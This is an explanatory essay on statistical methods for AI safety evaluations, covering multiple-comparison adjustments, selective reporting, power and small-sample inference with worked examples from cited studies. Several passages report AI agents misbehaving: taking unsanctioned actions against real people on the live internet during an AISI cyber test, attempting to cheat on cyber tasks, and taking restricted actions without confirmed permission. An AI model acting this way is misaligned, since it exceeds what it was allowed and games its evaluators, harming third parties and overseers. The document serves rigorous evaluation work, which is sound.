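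The 5.37% figure is poorly suited to judging a gap between totals, because score changes in opposite directions cancel. About 16 of each model's 294 scores changed, but its total typically moved by only four questions, or 1.4 points. But neither threshold allows for luck in which questions were on the test. For a model that gets 83% of 294 questions right, that luck and the randomness in its answers together give a standard error of about 2.2 points.

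The study also shows why evaluators should fix the scoring rule in advance. Lee scored the same answers in ten defensible ways, including separate rankings for each language, and five different models came first in at least one. No leader was more than 2.7 points ahead. An evaluator who saw all ten rankings and published one could choose which of the five models to report as the winner.

### Screening tests on separate data

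Choosing a test by its results is safe if those results come from separate data. Jhang (2026) did this in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, which examined whether models judge better when they give five weighted estimates instead of one. With 20 hypotheses and six model configurations, the study had 120 possible tests.

Jhang first collected about 3,700 answers on development items that were not used in the final tests. On one set of probability problems, for example, every configuration was already close to perfect, which left little room to measure an improvement. After this screening and simulations of statistical power, 45 tests remained. One configuration, Qwen3-8B, had no eligible tests, but Jhang still reports its results as descriptive.

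The final data had about 22,000 answers. Jhang marks each of the 45 tests in a single chart, including those that found nothing:

| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Not significant | 33 |
| Significant only when missing answers are left out | 1 |
| Significant, but not clearly larger than the smallest effect of interest | 10 |
| Significant and clearly larger than the smallest effect of interest | 1 |

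The test in the second row shows how much a missing answer can matter. Asking for five estimates seemed to raise one measure of bias by 1.6 points (p = 0.011) on the 89 of 90 items with complete data. When Jhang included the last item and filled in its missing values with the least favourable ones possible, the effect fell to 1.1 points and the p-value rose to 0.17. The chart still shows the original result but marks it as unconfirmed.

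Before the final data arrived, Jhang set the smallest effect of interest at 5 points for most measures. Only one result clearly exceeded it, and it was harmful. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its error by 10.7 points on one task. Listing only the significant results would have hidden that most of the tests found nothing.

### Adjusting for many comparisons

Testing many cells makes false positives likely, and two adjustments for this are common.

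Holm's method limits the chance of any false positive. The evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the results before it as significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that count as significant. For a limit of 5% across m tests, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/m, and so on. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones. This limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of related ones.

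Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.022, 0.035 and 0.30. Under Holm's method, only the first is significant, because 0.015 is above 0.05/4. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the first four are significant, because 0.035 is below 4 × 0.05/5. Holm's method suits a claim that one particular model is dangerous, where a single false positive is serious, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of cells to investigate further.

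With twenty models and ten trials each, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025, so a model needs at least 8 successes to be significantly above 30%. No model can be significantly below 30%, because a model with a true rate of 30% has no successes 2.8% of the time, which is more than the threshold of 0.25%.

Researchers name a few primary comparisons in advance because each comparison faces a less strict significance threshold when there are fewer of them. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) tested whether AI agents in invented companies check that they have permission before they act. One experiment gave six models 29 tasks, varying whether the request named the necessary check and whether establishing the deciding fact required one lookup or several pieces of evidence. Zhao and Lin named three primary comparisons, adjusted by Holm's method, and 60 secondary ones, adjusted by Benjamini-Hochberg.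 Holm's first threshold was 0.017 for the three primary comparisons, and would have been 0.0008 if the method had been applied to all 63 together.

None of the primary comparisons was significant. When the evidence was harder to assemble, naming the check raised safety by 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 5.2. Zhao and Lin later found problems in four tasks. Without those tasks, the effect was 3.0 points and the interval excluded zero (0.6 to 5.7), but the adjusted p-value was still 0.08. They report the second estimate as an analysis chosen after seeing the results and keep the original estimate as the main one.

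They also disclose two changes to the plan. Before looking at any pilot results, they replaced two models that were already near the maximum safety score with two others. Because of this selection, the six models' overall safety rate is a poor guide to models in general. They also ran two rounds instead of the one their registered rule called for, because the pilot scores were so close to the maximum that they hardly varied. Readers need to know that this decision relied on pilot results.

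A separate experiment is a good example of how to present cells that researchers picked for their results. Agents took restricted actions in 10.3% of runs when the evidence about permission was missing, compared with 3.5% when it clearly showed they had no permission. Four of the 27 tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 restricted actions taken when evidence was missing. Zhao and Lin print those four next to a row for the other 23, and label the selection as post hoc. Without the four tasks, the gap falls from 6.8 points to 1.8. Some of that fall would occur even if all the tasks were alike, because the tasks removed were the ones with the highest counts.

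Neither adjustment corrects the size of an effect, so a result that remains significant is still likely to be exaggerated. The adjustments also account only for the comparisons that the researchers declare.

### Private tests and withheld results

Selection can happen before an evaluator sees any scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that some developers could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and publish only the variant they preferred. They counted 27 variants that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed the paper's simulations and defended testing before release as a way to find out which variant people like best.

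Both the criticism and the defence are partly right. If the variants really differ, testing them helps the developer release a better model, but the score that got the variant chosen is still too high. In terms of the running example, the best of 27 equal variants with a true rate of 30% would average about 43% after fifty trials each, and about 34% after 500. Scoring the chosen variant only on fresh trials or votes removes this excess. It doesn't remove the advantage of testing more variants than other developers, so a leaderboard should also publish how many each developer tested.

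Letting developers withdraw disappointing results has a similar effect. Suppose each of the twenty developers withholds any final result below 30%. About 55% of the results remain, and they average 35%. Listing each missing model with a note that its developer withheld the score would at least show readers that the table is incomplete.

### What to fix before the first trial

Evaluators should publish a dated plan before they run anything, or lodge it somewhere that records the date. Lee fixed the scoring rules in a dated file, but the threshold for deciding whether to build a router appears only in the project's own reports. As Lee points out, readers have to take the timing of that threshold on trust. The plan should contain:

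- every model and test, the number of trials per cell, and the order in which they will run
- the scoring rule, the treatment of failed runs, and the reasons for which a trial may be repeated
- the few comparisons that matter most, with the adjustment for their number
- the number of trials a cell needs before it appears in a ranking or comparison
- the dates or trial counts at which interim results will come out
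- a procedure for checking and reporting a single serious incident

The interim dates matter because releasing results when they look striking is a way of selecting them. The plan can change later, as Zhao and Lin's did, if the evaluators record the change, the reason for it and which results they had already seen.

### What to publish at an interim stage

The overall rate across all models is usually the most useful interim figure, because it is far more precise than any one model's rate. If evaluators also publish the cells, they should publish all of them as counts, with the models in alphabetical order. They should also note how much a typical cell is likely to change before the battery is complete, and that the highest and lowest cells will probably move towards the average.

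Evaluators shouldn't wait for the final table to report a confirmed case of serious behaviour. They can describe what the model did and give the number of trials so far, without presenting the result as a reliable rate or a comparison with other models.

### What the final table must show

The final table needs a row for every planned cell, including those that never ran. For each one, it should give the planned and completed trials, the successes, an interval, and the reason for anything missing. An extract might look like this:

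| Model | Planned | Completed | Successes | 95% interval | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% | Budget ran out; not ranked |
| C | 50 | 40 | 20 | 35% to 65% | Provider withdrew model; final rate between 40% and 60% |
| D | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.4% to 10% | Complete; transcript of the one success checked |
| G | 50 | 0 | none | none | Never run; no access to the model |

If a cell had extra trials or a rerun, the report should state this in the cell's row and also give the result under the original plan. For comparisons, it should list every planned test with its result and clearly label any test added later.

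The list should also include work that the evaluators prepared but left out. Zhao and Lin disclose that they built an easier version of their 29 tasks and never ran it, and that a harder set of 14 tasks is ready but untested. Without that information, readers couldn't tell whether the evaluators never ran an experiment or ran it and didn't report the results.

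## What a few per-model results can support

Readers draw very different kinds of conclusion from a published table. Ten trials can be all the evidence one conclusion needs and almost no evidence for another. Most claims about the models in a battery are of four types:

| Claim | What the evidence mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| The behaviour has occurred | Whether somebody has confirmed the event |
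| One model does it at a certain rate | Independent trials of that model |
| One model does it more often than another | Trials of both models, and the size of the gap |
| Models in general do it | The number of independent models |

### One confirmed case

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

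These cases show that both models can behave this way under the conditions of the test. One confirmed run from each model would have been enough, and later runs without incident could not overturn it. But someone has to read the record of a flagged run before it counts. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will flag about five of 500 runs from a model that never misbehaves.

The same cases are poor evidence of how often Mythos 5 does this. It did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and the Wilson interval would be 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI had also opened internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so even a precise rate would apply only to that set-up.

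The counts also don't rule out misbehavior in the other five models. Those models had 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs has a 13% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

### Six in ten against three in ten

A cyber range is a simulated network on which evaluators test whether an agent can carry out a long attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives results for two models on one such range. A newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

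Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap between two equally good models. There were nine successes in twenty runs. If the models are equally good, each of the 167,960 ways to place nine successes among twenty runs is equally likely. To give one model six of them, choose six of its ten runs (210 ways) and three of the other model's ten (120 ways). That makes 25,200 ways, or 15% of the total. The other splits work the same way:

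| Split of the nine successes | Probability if the models are equal |
|---|---|
| 5 and 4, either way round | 63.0% |
| 6 and 3 | 30.0% |
| 7 and 2 | 6.4% |
| 8 and 1 | 0.5% |
| 9 and 0 | 0.01% |

The p-value, 0.37, is the total probability of the observed split and every less likely one. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would show a gap at least this large in 37% of comparisons.

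Combining the two Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval of −12 to +60 points for Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. This is evidence against GPT-5.5 being much better on this range. It doesn't show that the models are equally good, because Mythos Preview could be anywhere from slightly worse to far better.

With ten runs each, the test also misses most real differences. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, it would give a significant result only 12% of the time. When one model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the other must succeed in at least 9 for the difference to be significant.

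An earlier calculation with uniform priors gave a 90% probability that a model with 6 out of 10 has a higher true rate than one with 3 out of 10. This is consistent with the p-value of 0.37 from Fisher's test, which counts gaps in both directions and includes the whole 15% probability of the observed split. Counting only one direction and half of that 15% gives 11%, close to the 10% Bayesian probability that the model with 3 out of 10 has the higher true rate. Someone who must pick one model should pick the one with 6 out of 10 if either mistake would be equally bad.

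The p-value is valid only if the runs are independent and nobody chose the two models because of the gap between their results. In the incident described above, Fisher's test on 9 of 43 runs against 1 of 35 gives p = 0.02, but agents built on each other's work, so the runs were not independent and the p-value overstates the evidence that the two models differ.

All twenty runs also used the same range, so more runs would improve the comparison only for that range. A finer score would give more information per run. AISI recorded one such score, the number of the range's 32 steps each model completed, which distinguishes a near miss from an early failure.

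### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

The difference between the two models is not significant. Many readers would conclude this from the overlap between their Wilson intervals, 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, but overlap is an unreliable test of significance.

Two estimates can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If both have the same standard error, the intervals overlap until the gap between the estimates reaches 2 × 1.96, or 3.9, standard errors. The gap is already significant at 1.96 × √2, or 2.8, standard errors, because the two errors are unlikely to be large and in opposite directions at once. For example, 15 successes in 50 gives an interval from 19% to 44%, and 27 in 50 gives one from 40% to 67%. These intervals overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.03.

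Requiring two models' intervals to be separate is roughly the same as testing for a difference at a threshold of 0.6% instead of 5%. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence that the models differ, but the models may still differ if their intervals overlap. To compare two models, an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference between them.

### Comparing models on the same items

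Separate intervals also don't account for whether the models were tested on the same items. Models E and F in the earlier table of reporting rules had 15 and 25 successes in 50 trials each. If they were tested on different items, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.07.

If both models were tested on the same items, the evaluator can sort the results into four groups. Suppose both models passed 12 items, both failed 22, F alone passed 13 and E alone passed 3. The totals are still 25 for F and 15 for E. The 34 items on which the models agree don't help to show which is better. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed any of the other 16 items, as in 16 tosses of a fair coin. On that assumption, McNemar's exact test gives a probability of 0.02 for a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3.

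Ten shared items are still very few. For the difference between two models to be significant at the 0.05 level, one would have to do better than the other on at least six items, because five wins and no losses give a p-value of 0.0625.

Pairing saves more items the more the two models find the same ones hard. When their scores have equal variance, the share of items saved equals the correlation between the scores. In a worked example, Miller wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 points, with item scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. With separate items, each model needs about 1,450. With shared items, about 730 are enough. (Miller's own figure is 969, because the example uses a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference where its assumptions give 1/12.)

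Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes results for each item. Two percentages aren't enough, because the same totals could come from 16 disagreements or from 40. If there were 40, split 25 to 15, the p-value would be 0.15.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, a common approximation is

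runs of each model = 16 × variance of one run / gap²

For pass/fail trials, the variance is p(1 − p), averaged over the two models. The exact multiplier is 15.7, which gives these numbers for separate items:

| True rates | Trials of each model |
|---|---|
| 30% and 80% | 12 |
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 30% and 50% | 90 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,400 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |

Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, so it requires somewhat more trials than the first few rows show. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many trials.

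In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores varied on one long task. Each agent received working code that predicts late flights and had to improve it. The score was the improved code's AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. AUC is the chance that the code ranks a late flight above one that left on time.

They ran each pairing of agent and model 52 times under the same settings. On the smaller model they compared, the scores within one pairing had a standard deviation of about 0.0104. The formula then gives the number of runs for the gaps they observed:

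| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller, same three agents | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best against worst agent on the larger model | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best against worst agent on the smaller model | 0.0039 | 113 |

With about 150 usable runs of each model, the benefit of upgrading to the larger model was clear, at 7.1 standard errors from zero. But someone who ran each model once would have seen the smaller one do better 28% of the time. When both sides of a comparison used the same model, the weaker side had the better three-run average in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

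The numbers for agents are probably too low for planning, because they are based on the widest gaps in the data. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka advise choosing the smallest gap that would change a decision and planning for that. The number of runs needed also depends on which data the claim is meant to cover. When they scored the same code on flights from the following year, the larger model's advantage fell from about 0.9 standard deviations to 0.44. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 83 runs of each model.

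The study also shows that a twofold difference in failures can be weak evidence of a difference in reliability. Of 156 runs, the larger model failed to deliver code that worked and followed the data rules in 12, and the smaller model failed in 6. Fisher's test gives p = 0.22 for this difference.

Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the model upgrade did. A team that only wants a good predictor doesn't need to know which agent is better on average, so a few runs can be enough.

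### Behaviour that never appeared

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals already give an upper limit for a model that shows no instances of a behaviour. A simpler, one-sided 95% limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately

upper limit = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. This is the rule of three. The limit is a little lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval. No instances in 50 trials leaves rates up to about 6% open, and a limit of 1% takes 300 trials. For ten trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact calculation 26%.

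The limit applies only to situations like those tested. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a clean result means little unless the test would have brought out the behaviour in a model that has it. Kaur recommends measuring the test's ability to do this on a reference model known to be capable of the behaviour.

Kaur also calculated whether eight safety test suites are large enough to detect a drop in the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5%. None reached the usual 80% power. These four cover the range:

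| Suite | Items | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

A test that looks only for a reduction would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80% power. This calculation treats the two models' results as unrelated, so pairing the results would reduce the number if the models fail on the same prompts. For a behaviour with a rate of 8%, half of the suites are large enough. The audit uses only the number of items in each suite, so it assesses their size and not their quality. XSTest measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz.

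A suite too small to compare two models can still put an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful responses. If a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 0.57%, assuming the prompts are independent. A developer could use this to claim a rate below 1%, but not that a new model is twice as safe as the old one. The limit is of little use for much rarer behaviour, because a model with a rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to the 520 prompts 59% of the time.

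One observed failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result, depending on the rates being compared. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts is 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, and exactly one failure is 1.5 times as likely at the higher one. The failure is slightly stronger evidence, but both results are weak evidence. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Exactly one failure is still about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would usually produce about five.

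### Failures that three samples miss

A model can also fail on a prompt only some of the time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave about 225 safety prompts to four models, all small or old. With three samples per prompt at temperature zero, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then took 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, and 50 and 20 at two higher temperatures. Many prompts that had looked safe produced occasional failures, and for most prompts the estimates settled only after about 20 to 50 samples.

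Three samples often miss an occasional failure. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, three samples will show no failure 73% of the time. With twenty samples, that drops to 12%, and with fifty, to 0.5%.

Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates failure is true of prompts labelled safe because three samples showed no failures. It isn't true of a model's average failure rate, because estimates that are too low and too high cancel out, as they do for rare behaviours in small cells. Three samples of each prompt can therefore give a fair estimate of the overall rate and still be too few to certify that any one prompt is safe.

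The study also found that models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in failure rate, and that their ranking changed. More samples may not be the only reason, because the repeated tests included higher temperatures and the scoring was different. Some responses got half marks in the benchmark scores, while each response was counted separately in the failure rates.

Evaluators who sample each prompt several times should report whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. Users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which the card doesn't give.

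### When the models are the sample

A claim such as "six of eight models do this" treats each model as one observation. If the eight were independent draws from models in general, the Wilson interval for the share that do it would be 41% to 93%. Running a thousand trials on each model would show more clearly which of the eight do it, but wouldn't narrow that interval.

With few trials per model, even the split between the six models that showed the behaviour and the two that didn't may be due to chance. Suppose all eight have the same true rate of 13% and are tested ten times each. On average, six will show the behaviour at least once and two won't, so a headline about the two that resisted would be misleading.

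Models from one developer also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they often share training data and methods. If the eight models come from two developers, with four each and a correlation of 0.5 between models from the same developer, the correction for related items divides the sample size by 2.5. The eight models then provide about as much evidence as three unrelated ones.

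AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* makes a claim of this kind. AISI used an automated monitor to find runs in which models broke the rules of a cyber task to get a solution, and found attempts by every model tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
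|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs, and the other percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. That is enough to show that each of the five models attempts to cheat and, if the runs are independent, to distinguish the highest rate from the lowest. But the monitor misses some cases, and it may miss them more often in some models than in others.

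The evidence about models in general is much weaker. If the five models were independent, all five cheating would be compatible with a cheating rate as low as 55% among all models. If the two developers are the independent units, two out of two is compatible with a rate as low as 22%. AISI reports no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable, but five models are too few to rule out a moderate trend in either direction.

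An evaluator can test whether a pattern depends on one model by leaving out each model in turn and repeating the calculation. The average of the five cheating rates is 11.0%, and it stays between 10.2% and 11.8% whichever model is left out. When several models come from the same developer, leaving them all out together is a better check. The average then changes more, to about 8.5% without OpenAI's models and 12.7% without Anthropic's.

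AISI did the same for a trend over time. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the trend. The check can't detect a problem that affects every model, and all the estimates used the same tasks, only six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. It also couldn't predict how the next models would perform, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond the trend.

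### When a small sample is enough

Small samples can often reveal large differences between models. If two models have true rates of 10% and 90%, ten runs of each will give a significant result on Fisher's test 96% of the time. Small samples can also show that something is possible. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed a second AISI range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. Three successes were enough to show that a model could complete it, even though the interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 60%.

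If evaluators wait for a precise rate, their warning can come too late to be useful. The checkpoint that completed both ranges was a later version of a model that AISI had already reported on. If evaluators spend months measuring one version precisely, developers may replace it before the results are published.

A decision also need not wait for a p-value below 0.05. That threshold limits false positives but doesn't reflect how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the probability that it is unsafe, multiplied by the loss from releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should wait whenever the odds that the model is unsafe are above 1 to 100. A few bad runs can easily raise the odds above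 that level without making any comparison statistically significant.

The weakness of this argument is that almost any suspicion justifies a delay if the assumed harm is large enough, and people disagree about the harms and the starting odds. False alarms also make later warnings less credible, which is another reason to report early cases without claiming a reliable rate. AISI did this with its July incident. It gave the number of runs, said it couldn't yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, and argued that the behaviour deserved attention anyway because it was "possible, sustained, and new".
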